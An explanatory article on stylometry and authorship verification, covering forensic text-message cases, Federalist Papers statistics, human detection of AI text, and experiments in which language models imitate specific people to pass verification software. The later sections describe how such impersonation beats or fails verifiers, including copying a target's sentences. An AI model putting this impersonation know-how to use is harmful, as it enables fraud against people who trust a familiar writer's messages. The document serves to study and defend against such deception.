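# Trust in written text when AI can imitate a person's style

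## What writing style used to show about a writer

Stylometry measures habits of wording, spelling and punctuation to learn about a text's writer. Scholars have used it to settle who wrote anonymous essays, and police have used it to work out who was typing on a missing person's phone. Both uses assume that a style is hard to fake. Language models, which are AI systems that generate text, can now imitate a particular person's style at almost no cost, so that assumption needs checking.

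Jenny Nicholl disappeared in the north of England on 30 June 2005, and somebody later sent four text messages from her phone. The forensic linguist Tim Grant reproduces all four in *Txt 4n6* (2010). One includes "mite b in trub wiv me dad" and ends with "camping was great.ave2 go cya". It appeared to come from a young woman who had left home and wanted no fuss.

A message like this raises three separate questions: which person wrote it, whether a person or a machine chose the words, and who must bear the consequences if it deceives or harms someone. In 2005 nobody needed to ask whether a machine had chosen the words. The messages came from Nicholl's handset, but that didn't establish who was holding it.

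The person responsible for a text need not be the one who wrote it. A manager who signs a letter is responsible for it whether she, her assistant or a language model drafted it. Proof that a machine composed a threat does not clear the man who sent it, so an AI-text detector (software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text) cannot determine who is liable for a fraud. Style has mostly served as evidence of which person wrote something.

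### Habits that writers barely notice

In *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, who develops software for identifying who wrote a text, notes that a salad fork can be described as lying to the left of the plate, on the left, at the left, or to the left side. He knows of no social or mental trait that determines which phrase a person uses, but each person tends to keep using the same one.

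Function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, link the more meaningful words in a sentence. Gill and Swartz (2011) treat them as signs of a writer's unconscious preferences on any topic. A writer who turns from elections to armies will use "war" more often, but will use "of" and "by" about as often as before.

Short messages contain too few function words for reliable counting, so linguists look at spelling and punctuation instead. In one dispute over who wrote 20 text messages, Grant had about 200 known messages from each of two candidates. One always typed "dont" and the other always typed "dnt". The first always spelled "just" in full, while the second did so about a third of the time and otherwise typed "jst". Even a "just" spelled in full was therefore weak evidence for the first candidate, who was about three times as likely to write it.

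In *TXT 4N6* (2013), Grant writes that identifying an author by style requires consistency within one person's writing and distinctiveness between the people who might have written the text. He doubts that it requires a linguistic fingerprint, a style unique in the whole population. If only two people could have sent a message, the analyst just needs to tell those two apart, though some pairs write too much alike for anyone to do so.

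### The Federalist Papers

The most famous stylometric study concerns 77 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison were both credited with the same twelve essays. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted words to try to determine which man wrote each one.

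Average sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since it was 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The word "upon" distinguished them far better, because Hamilton used it about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. Mosteller and Wallace set aside words such as "war", whose frequency depends on the subject, and ended with 30 words. They estimated how often each man used these words from roughly 94,000 words of Hamilton's writing and 114,000 of Madison's.

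They then calculated how probable each word's count in a disputed paper would be if Hamilton had written it and if Madison had. Their simplified example uses "also". Suppose Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word paper contains it four times. If the word appears at random around a steady rate, the chance of exactly four uses is 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under its rival, which here is about ten in Madison's favor. If the words behave independently, their ratios multiply, so many modest clues can together give strong evidence.

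What the ratio does to a belief follows from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. Four uses of "also" would move a reader who started at even odds to about 10 to 1 for Madison. The same evidence would still leave a reader who started at 999 to 1 for Hamilton at about 100 to 1 for Hamilton.

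Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed Federalist papers. The odds in his favour were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and next lowest for No. 56, at 800 to 1. When they tested their preferred calculation on 48 pieces known to be by Hamilton and 50 known to be by Madison, it gave the right author every time.

Mosteller and Wallace were wary of their own larger odds, though. When they assumed that a writer's rate of using a word varies from piece to piece instead of staying steady, the odds on one known Hamilton paper changed by a factor of 22,000. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that the book edition they worked from had dropped, and restoring it cut the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. Word counts also don't allow for what they called "outrageous events", such as one man heavily rewriting the other's draft or a mistake in the arithmetic.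 Given those possibilities, they thought even odds of thousands to one might be a bit extreme.

### What a match is worth

A simpler, hypothetical test reports only "match" or "no match". It finds a match in 90% of pairs of texts by the same person and wrongly finds one in 5% of pairs by different people. That 5% is its false-positive rate. Dividing 90 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 18 for a match.

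A match multiplies the odds by 18, but how strong the resulting evidence is depends on the base rate, which here is the probability, before any testing, that a given person wrote the message. If only two people could have written it and both are equally likely, the prior odds are 1 to 1. A match with one of them raises the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If a hundred people could equally well have written it, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 99, and a match raises them only to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. The probability stays low because about five of the 99 people who did not write the message will match by chance.

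The identification of J. K. Rowling as Robert Galbraith shows how much the starting point matters. In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received an anonymous tip that she had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under that name. Juola cut the novel into 11 sections and compared each section with one novel each by Rowling, Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He did this four times, using a different feature each time. The table gives the number of sections that came closest to each author.

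| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| The 100 commonest words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Groups of four adjacent characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The results were mixed, and McDermid beat Rowling easily on one feature, but Rowling was the only author who came first or second in all four tests. Juola reasoned that an unconnected author has an even chance of placing in the top two of four, and so a one in 16 chance of doing it in all four tests. That false-positive rate of about 6% is probably too low, because the calculation treats the tests as independent even though all four draw on the same words.

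Even taken at face value, the style evidence had a likelihood ratio of at most 16. If every novelist in Britain had been a candidate, Rowling would still have been unlikely to be the author. But the tip had already shortened the list, and the style evidence made a plausible suspicion strong enough to put to her agent. Rowling confirmed within a day that she was the author. Juola had not called the style evidence proof, because someone else could have written like Rowling, by accident or on purpose.

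### Killers who imitated their victims

In the Nicholl case, somebody had deliberately imitated Nicholl's texting style. Malcolm Coulthard, a linguist consulted by the police, compared the four disputed messages with texts that Nicholl had certainly written and with texts by her lover, David Hodgson. The disputed texts used shorthand that Nicholl also used, such as "u", "wiv" and "2" for "to", but they differed from hers in smaller habits. She wrote "my" and "myself", while the disputed texts have "me dad" and "meself". She left no space after the "2", as in "go2shop", while the disputed texts have one, as in "been2 kessick". Coulthard found nine such features that separated the two styles, and on these the disputed messages fit Hodgson's style but not Nicholl's.

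According to Grant, Coulthard told the court that Hodgson was one of a group of possible authors and that the language could not establish more than that. The jury, which also had other evidence, convicted Hodgson of murder in February 2008. An appeal against the linguistic evidence failed.

Grant later measured how similar the messages were. He recorded which of Coulthard's features each message contained and scored every pair of messages from 0 to 1 by the share of features they had in common. Pairs of Nicholl's own messages averaged only 0.23, because a short text has room for few features. Every pair made up of one Nicholl message and one Hodgson message scored zero. The disputed messages were significantly less like Nicholl's than hers were like one another, but Grant found no such difference for Hodgson's messages.

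The sums use eleven messages by Nicholl, seven by Hodgson and four in dispute. The zeros come partly from the choice of features, which Coulthard had picked because they told the two writers apart. Grant also warns that an expert who chooses features by eye may unintentionally choose those that suit an expected answer. Hodgson's own habits varied between texts. One of his ordinary messages has "in me", but two that police asked him to type have "my" and "myself". He could have disguised his style in those two, but nobody can tell from the texts alone whether he did.

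An earlier case had brought this kind of evidence into a British court. Danielle Jones disappeared on 18 June 2001, and within hours two texts went from her phone to her uncle, Stuart Campbell. Crime+Investigation's *The Danielle Jones case* quotes one thanking him for "BEIN SO NICE" and calling him the best uncle ever. It is all in capitals, but Danielle normally texted in lower case, according to Simply Forensic. Coulthard's analysis showed she was unlikely to have written the messages, and in December 2002 a jury convicted Campbell of her murder, at least partly on that evidence.

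### What copying used to cost

Both men knew their victims well and had strong reasons to get the messages right. Deliberate practice helps less than one might expect. MacLeod and Grant (2017) studied trainee undercover officers who had to pose as a particular person in live chat. The trainees had some thirty pages of that person's past conversations and two hours to prepare. Five of the seven used "lol", which she never typed. They noticed that her favourite spelling of "yes" was "yh", but 14% of their own versions were "yeh", which she never used. After lessons from the two linguists, "lol" almost vanished from their chats, but "yeh" did not. The trainees seem to have fallen back on a general idea of how young people type.

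Human imitation could still work. In *Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages* (2023), De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen asked Dutch students to imagine that a friend had died and to text her mother or another friend as though she were alive. Those who had to copy her style got 15 minutes with her real conversations. The students changed their writing a great deal, most of all when they had her messages in front of them.

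Reviewing earlier work, de Boer and colleagues report that software often attributed imitated texts to the person imitated, and that writers tend to slip back into their usual style towards the end of longer texts. In their own casework, they have had to add a caveat when disputed messages matched the victim's style, because the finding would be worthless if someone had copied it. Readers' main protection was the effort imitation took. A forger had to study one victim, notice habits the victim had never noticed, and keep them up for message after message.

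### How a language model imitates a style

A language model can reproduce a writing habit without first identifying it, because it assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. The simpler one is to put samples of a person's writing into the model's instructions. If the samples are full of "2moz" and lack commas, the model becomes more likely to write "2moz" and less likely to use commas. This does not change the model itself, and the effect ends when the samples are removed.

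The other way to imitate a person's style is further training, called fine-tuning. Training on a person's texts adjusts the model's internal settings so that it tends to write like that person even when it is given no samples. This takes more skill, and Gupta and Ishihara expect wrongdoers to prefer the cheaper method of supplying samples. They tested that method on six models available in January 2026 and found that most still had difficulty with it, as measured by authorship software.

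Imitation lowers the likelihood ratio of a match because it makes a match more probable when someone else wrote the message. The 5% in the invented test was the match rate for strangers who happened to write alike. If the other possible author is an imitator who can produce a match 60% of the time, the ratio falls from 18 to 1.5 (90 divided by 60), and a match is then almost no evidence. A mismatch keeps more of its value. The genuine writer fails the test 10% of the time and this imitator fails 40% of the time, so a failure is still four times as probable if the message is a fake. Coulthard's evidence against Nicholl's authorship was a mismatch of this kind.

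## What a reader can tell without tools

Most people who doubt a message go by the feeling they get from reading it, either that a machine wrote it or that it doesn't sound like the person named as its author. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgment, but they have tested judgments about machine authorship much more often.

### Spotting machine writing

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether short self-descriptions, like those in job, dating and Airbnb profiles, were written by a person or a language model. In the three main experiments, readers were right 50 to 52% of the time, about what random guessing would give. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right helped much.

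The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict because they shared rules of thumb, most of which were wrong. When Jakesch and colleagues selected machine-written descriptions that fit those rules, readers judged them human 66% of the time, compared with 52% for descriptions written by people.

Ordinary readers still do badly at recognising text from newer models. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 214 LinkedIn users one real post from before 2020 and three that a language model had reworked. The users were right 49% of the time, while answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the reworked ones, because they assumed a person had written the post when they were unsure.

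How readers judge a text seems to matter little to their accuracy. In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 390 Japanese adults to judge seven AI-written public comments and one by a person, and to explain what they had looked for. Some relied on gut feeling, others on phrasing, sentence structure or the overall pattern. Those who went by the overall pattern did slightly better, but still scored close to chance. Readers also tire. When Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate news passages, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 passages and fell after about 30. About 98% of the passages were machine-written, so the experiment shows little about how readers judge human writing.

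Accuracy varies with the kind of text. In an experiment in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified 96% of 160 answers by specialists and 70% of 160 by chatbots. Doctors answering patients' questions probably write less like a chatbot than people do when polishing a LinkedIn post.

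### Practised readers

Some people are much better than others at telling AI text from human text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with AI articles on the same topics. Four of the nine rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones, so their verdicts were little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used AI for writing work such as editing. They caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. These five then judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

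Individually, the five readers were less dependable. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when the newer model o1-Pro wrote them, and none when Russell and colleagues told o1-Pro which giveaways to avoid. The five were also hand-picked. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader in a first group, then looked for four more people with a similar background.

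In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a single informed reader judged 108 of 120 research introductions correctly. But using chatbots may not be enough to develop this skill. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 284 people held five-minute chats with a person and a machine, and neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of AI consistently predicted who could tell them apart. Editing AI prose for a living probably teaches more than chatting does, and an article gives a reader more evidence than a few lines of chat.

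Practice with feedback can help readers recognize AI text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had been right improved, while those who weren't told made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Feedback did not help the people who read profiles in the earlier experiments, possibly because they judged texts one at a time and the Czech speakers could compare two.

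### Imitations of well-known authors

Telling whether a machine wrote a passage is a different task from judging how well the passage captures a writer's style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested imitations of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing $75 for each imitation of up to 450 words. The writers had no time limit and received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material in their prompts.

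In a further round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, leaving out the passages that the imitators had to recreate. Training and running the model cost a median of $81 per author.

Readers then saw one AI passage beside one human passage, without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better written passage. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. A figure of 50% would mean no preference.

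| Readers and question | AI working from instructions and samples | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The ratio for MFA-trained readers judging style after training is 8.16. With only two passages to choose from, the odds ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI passage, so 8.16 corresponds to picking it about 74% of the time. The left-hand column uses the same conversion.

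Training also made the models' writing harder for software to detect. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the passages that models wrote from instructions but only 3% of those by trained models. Clichés partly explain the difference. MFA-trained readers had marked down the passages that Pangram scored as most likely to be machine-written, partly because of clichés. After training, the clichés no longer had a measurable effect.

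The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Nobody asked the readers to identify a passage's author, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would have mistaken an imitation for the real author's work. The human passages were also imitations, so the experiment didn't compare the AI with the real authors. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, by contrast, describes creative writing students who preferred AI imitations to the writers' own work or couldn't tell them apart. Each trained model generated only one passage, so the right-hand column is based on 30 AI passages.

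In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers names the novelist Tony Tulathimutte as one of the authors whose voices were harder to copy. He has written fewer books to train on, and his style depends on transgressive humour, internet slang and sharp changes of tone. His style is probably the better explanation, because the amount of training text made almost no difference to readers' preferences across the 30 authors.

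Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz as support. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI chose the human passages and that not all of them were especially good.

### Imitations of someone the reader knows

A person who gets a text from her sister has an advantage over all these readers, because she may have read thousands of her sister's messages. Very few experiments test how much that helps. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute chats with someone they knew or with a language model imitating that person. Participants accepted the real person as genuine in 71% of chats and the best imitator in 44%. That imitator was a small model with further training on the person's messages and a store of memories drawn from them. The best model that used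 a sample conversation and memories without further training was accepted in 25%.

Even friends and siblings struggled to spot imitations if they seldom texted the person, while those who texted often did better. A feeling of recognition is weak evidence that the person wrote the text, because a reader is only about 1.6 times as likely to accept the real person's writing as the best imitator's (71 divided by 44).

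In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), seven friends of one volunteer ranked the volunteer's real replies against AI imitations built from ten years of messages. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer did not. Familiarity evidently helped, but with one volunteer and twelve judges, the study is too small to show how much.

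Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had 20 friends of one researcher chat simultaneously with him and with an AI imitating him. The friends, who had known him for more than six years on average, picked the real man 13 times. In ten other games, the AI competed with one of his friends, who was also imitating him, and the judge took the AI for him in seven. When ordinary groups of three friends played with a human impostor, judges were right in 17 of 30 games. All of these results are compatible with guessing.

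The friends' explanations are more informative than their scores. Several thought the AI used too many emojis. One noticed that it typed "let's gooooo" early in a chat, when the researcher usually saves it for the end. Another recognised the real researcher because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party, while the AI had not mentioned it when given the same opening.

Across the three experiments, AI imitated only 14 people, using models from 2024. The judges also knew they were being tested on identity. Someone reading a colleague's email has no such warning and would probably miss more imitations.

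### Which cues to trust

The table lists the signs that readers mention most, what they usually take each sign to mean, and whether the evidence bears them out.

| Cue | Usual conclusion | What the evidence shows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical mistakes | Often a machine | Misleading; texts with mistakes were 15% less likely to be AI | Jakesch and colleagues |
| Long words and rare phrases | A machine | Misleading; mostly people's writing | Jakesch and colleagues |
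| "I", family life | A person | No use; about equally common in both | Jakesch and colleagues |
| Neutral tone | A machine | Misleading; many false alarms | Russell and colleagues |
| Slang and contractions | A person | Misleading once o1-Pro used them | Russell and colleagues |
| Nonsense and repetition | A machine | Sound but weak in 2022; repetition still gave away a chat imitator | Jakesch and colleagues; Wellyanto and colleagues |
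| Stock words such as "testament" and "crucial" | A machine | Useful to practised readers, but also a cause of false alarms | Russell and colleagues |
| Formulaic sentences, quotations that all sound alike | A machine | Useful to practised readers | Russell and colleagues |
| A friend's habits, overdone | An imitator | Helped some friends; very small numbers | Wellyanto and colleagues |

Fluency belongs with the doubtful signs. Practised readers did treat flawless grammar as a hint of AI, but professional editors produce flawless grammar too.

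Useful cues can go out of date within months. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude included somebody called Emily or Sarah, and only one of the five practised readers noticed. When o1-Pro arrived partway through the work, it tended to use the names of real people, so that cue disappeared. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites an earlier drop in readers' accuracy, from 58% for texts by GPT-2 to 50% for texts by its successor, GPT-3.

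### Acting on a suspicion

Over all 300 articles, the five practised readers individually caught an average of 87% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the human ones. If a teacher with the same skill reads 100 essays, ten of them by AI, she will catch about nine and wrongly suspect about five honest students, so more than a third of her suspicions will be false. A teacher with the inexperienced readers' error rates will catch six and suspect 47 honest students.

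Real essays could be harder to judge than articles by professional journalists. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI. They called 13 AI-written, 12 a mixture of human and AI writing, and 5 human-written.

No school or employer should accuse anyone on odds like these, however sure the reader feels, but a suspicion is reason enough to ask questions. In the chats that Shi and colleagues ran, asking "Are you AI?" did not expose the models, but asking about the day's news or where the other party was at that moment reliably did. A model with web access could now answer the question about the news, and one with access to someone's old messages could answer a question about a shared holiday. Calling the person on a number the reader already has is safer. If the dispute is over who wrote an essay or a letter, the reader can ask the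 supposed writer to explain it and compare it with other writing that is certainly theirs.

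## Comparing a disputed text with a person's known writing

Malcolm Coulthard compared the messages from Jenny Nicholl's phone with her earlier texts by eye. Software can make the same kind of comparison by measurement, which lets its users find out in advance how often it makes mistakes. Linguists use the term authorship verification for testing whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, using samples of that person's writing. Finding the writer when there is no suspect is a separate problem.

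Several research teams have had language models imitate particular people and then run the imitations through verification software. The software rejected almost every imitation in some experiments and accepted almost every one in others. The results depended on how the software works and what each team gave it.

### How a verification works

Suppose an accounts clerk gets an email in her manager's name asking her to send a payment to a new bank account. To test whether the manager or somebody else wrote it, an examiner has to specify what kind of writer the other person might be, because a stranger writing in his own style would produce quite a different text from an impostor imitating the manager's old emails. Developers usually set up verification software to detect the stranger.

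The analyst then collects writing that is certainly the manager's and that resembles the disputed email in kind and length. Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, tested how a change in the kind of text affects a tool calibrated on academic essays. The tool failed to match 2.5% of the pairs of passages by the same writer in other academic essays, but 27% in more conversational essays. (They report 94% overall accuracy on the conversational essays, but their counts give 85%.) It rarely matched passages by different people in either kind of essay, so the change mainly made it more likely to judge that one person's passages came from two people.

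Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. Jemama and Kumar's method was right about 70% of the time on texts of under 50 words, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It reached about 90% only on texts of more than 200 words. A request to change bank details might be only 40 words long.

The next step is to measure the texts. Older methods count features such as function words or short runs of characters. The runs of characters capture spelling, punctuation and word endings all at once. Some tools first replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their word class to hide the subject matter. Otherwise, two emails can look alike just because both mention invoices.

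An impostor can notice a writer's habit and still copy it wrongly. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but linguists who worked on the case saw that the two used them for different grammatical purposes. Zeng and Nini (2026) recount the case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* as a reminder that impostors copy what they notice.

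Newer tools compute a style embedding, a list of numbers that places similar styles close together. Developers train a neural network on texts by many writers, adjusting it until two texts by one person produce similar lists and texts by different people produce different ones. Nobody can read the separate numbers as "uses few commas" or "likes slang". To compare two texts, the software treats each list as an arrow and measures how far apart the arrows point:

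cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are the two lists, x · y is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |x| is the length of the arrow x. The distance is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

To interpret a distance of 0.25, the analyst needs to know what distances are normal. She measures many pairs of texts by other people, some pairs by the same writer and some by different writers, and finds the threshold that best separates the two groups. This step, called calibration, has to use the same kind of text as the disputed one.

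An analyst who reports only a match or a mismatch treats a pair of texts just under the threshold the same as a pair far below it. A likelihood ratio keeps the difference. It divides how often same-author pairs produce a distance like the one measured by how often different-author pairs do. Zeng and Nini give their results as the logarithm of this ratio, where a positive number favours the named person, a negative one favours somebody else, and zero favours neither. The analyst reports the ratio, and whoever knows the other facts of the case supplies the prior odds.

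### A test on product reviews

Gupta and Ishihara went through most of these steps with Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They drew 2,144 same-author pairs and 2,144 different-author pairs from 2,144 reviewers, and repeated the draw ten times. They tried six embedding models and kept LUAR, which separated the two groups best. The mean distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and the best threshold was 0.265. A random same-author pair would be closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time. The groups still overlapped, so some people's own reviews differed as much as reviews by two different people.

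They then chose the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike and had six language models imitate them. A model got three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a new one about a different kind of product. Each model worked once from brief instructions and once from detailed ones that forbade copying. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was below 0.265.

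The table gives the share that passed and the number of sentences repeated word for word from the samples. The two numbers in the last column come from the two sets of instructions. For comparison, the last row counts the sentences that the real reviewers repeated between one group of three reviews and another.

| Writer | Passed as the target | Sentences repeated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 and 690 |
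| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 and 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 and 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 and 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 and 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 and 1 |
| The real reviewers | – | 58 |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying. It reused whole sentences, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me", and lightly edited others, turning a complaint about Fitbit into the same complaint about "the developers". Telling it not to copy made little difference. The real reviewers repeated themselves far less, although comparing three reviews with three others gave more chances for repetition.

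Comparing embeddings can't distinguish a copied sentence from a well-imitated one, but a plain text search can. Anyone who checks a suspicious message should look for sentences copied from older ones. The search works only if the checker has the messages that the impostor copied from, and a fraudster who has broken into the manager's mailbox could use emails that the clerk never saw.

The other five models imitated their targets poorly. Claude's imitations were, on average, about as far from the target as a random other reviewer's work (0.377 against 0.371), and the remaining four models' were farther away. Each model kept a recognisable style of its own despite the samples. Simple word counts, with no embedding, were enough to sort reviews into the six models and humans with 87% accuracy.

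For five of the six models, the more alike a person's own reviews were, the closer the imitations came to them. This is partly arithmetic, because any text is farther on average from a scattered set of samples than from a tight one. Still, the steady habits that make someone's writing easy to verify may also make it easier to fake. Having an unusual style did not reliably make a person easier or harder to imitate.

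Gupta and Ishihara chose their 100 reviewers for consistency, which probably made the models look better at imitation than they would with less consistent writers. But none of the models could see the verification score and try again, as a determined impostor might.

### Why the experiments disagree

Zeng and Nini also found that imitations mostly failed, this time with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For emails, text messages and tweets, they had it rewrite one person's text in the style of each of the other writers, so that only the style should vary. They tried four sets of instructions, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and chose among them. Six verification tools, three of them neural networks, compared the results with the imitated writer's real writing. The great majority of the likelihood ratios pointed to a different author, most strongly for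 tweets and least strongly for emails. Elaborate instructions did not consistently work better than the single sentence. One of the neural tools, AdHominem, gave ratios so close to 1 that they supported neither conclusion about authorship.

Oddly, some tools rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations, but this is partly because LUAR did poorly on the ordinary emails. A rate can rise by 69% only if it starts below 60%, so LUAR must have wrongly matched at least 40% of the email pairs that different people had written. The same embedding had worked well on Amazon reviews.

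Zeng and Nini think the imitations stood out because people repeat themselves, while GPT-4o's versions had a more varied vocabulary than the real writers' texts. They suspect that the neural tools were partly detecting machine writing, not only the absence of the target's style. If so, the tools would perform less well as models stopped sounding like machines.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) report very different numbers in *Catch Me If You Can?*. They gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and had each model write that text from the summary. Their verification software then compared each imitation with the original. It accepted as the same person's work 95 to 97% of imitated news articles, about 96% of emails, 50 to 66% of Reddit posts and 17 to 21% of blog posts.

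The high figures for news and email mostly reflect subject matter. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the summary, without writing samples, the software still accepted 93 to 94% of the news articles and 85 to 86% of the emails. The model had no samples of the person's style to imitate, so the software was treating shared content as evidence of shared authorship. Adding the samples raised acceptance by one to four percentage points for news and about eleven for email.

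Results from a second tool, which picked the most likely writers from the full list, support this reading. For emails, it put the target among its top five out of 150 in only 56 to 62% of cases. Still, a verifier that confuses content with style is dangerous in practice, because an impostor writing to the clerk will naturally write about the same payments and suppliers as her manager.

Jemama and Kumar's results need the same caution. They tested five open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families on student essays. When the models had only a statistical description of the writer's habits, 3 to 7% of the imitations passed. With one or two of the writer's paragraphs to work from, 68 to 100% passed, and when a model had to continue a half-finished essay, at least 97% did. But Jemama and Kumar built their same-author pairs from the first and last 500 words of a single essay, so the tool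 could score well partly because the topics matched. One of its two measurements was an embedding designed to compare meanings, so a continuation of an essay on the French Revolution could match the first half on topic alone, whoever wrote it.

The imitator's effort also matters. The imitators in these experiments mostly worked from samples and instructions, without feedback from the software. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) tested more strategic impersonation with open-source models and reported success rates of up to 78% against modern verification systems. That is the best result, not a typical one, but it should worry a bank or a court most because a serious fraudster will also look for the best result.

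People could fool authorship attribution software by imitating another writer's style before language models existed. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey, describes how paid online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then wrote about their own day in his style. Two kinds of attribution software attributed the imitations to McCarthy half the time. The software chose from a list of authors, so an imitation only had to resemble McCarthy's writing more than that of anyone else on the list.

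The effect of model choice is harder to judge. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models, all available in January 2026, on the same task. Success rates ranged from zero to a third, mainly because one model copied, so the result doesn't show which model imitates style best. It is also weak evidence about the stronger models released later in 2026. Most of these teams also left out fine-tuning, which made imitations of novelists much more convincing to readers.

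An imitation that passes a style test may still fail a test for machine writing. Jemama and Kumar measured how easily an older language model could predict each word of a text from the words before it. At one cut-off, about 90% of the imitations were predictable enough to be flagged, against about 15% of the human essays. This is compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding that imitations use more varied words, since a text can have a large vocabulary and still be predictable. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the commercial detector GPTZero identified most imitations as AI-written. Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails escaped detection most often, with 54% passing as human.

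### Imitating someone from memory

All of these impostors needed samples, but some models have already learned how certain people write. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum where each was active, but no examples of the users' writing. They asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then showed each comment to Opus 5.5 again and asked who had written it.

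Whether Opus 5.5 could identify a person from its own imitations depended on how familiar the person was to the model. Desai and colleagues sorted the accounts by whether the model rated the username as familiar and whether it had correctly named the user from real comments. It named the target from at least one of its own imitations for 74 of the 166 accounts that met both conditions, 9 of the 219 familiar accounts that it had failed to recognise from real comments, and none of the 149 accounts that met neither condition. The success rate over all 565 accounts was 16%.

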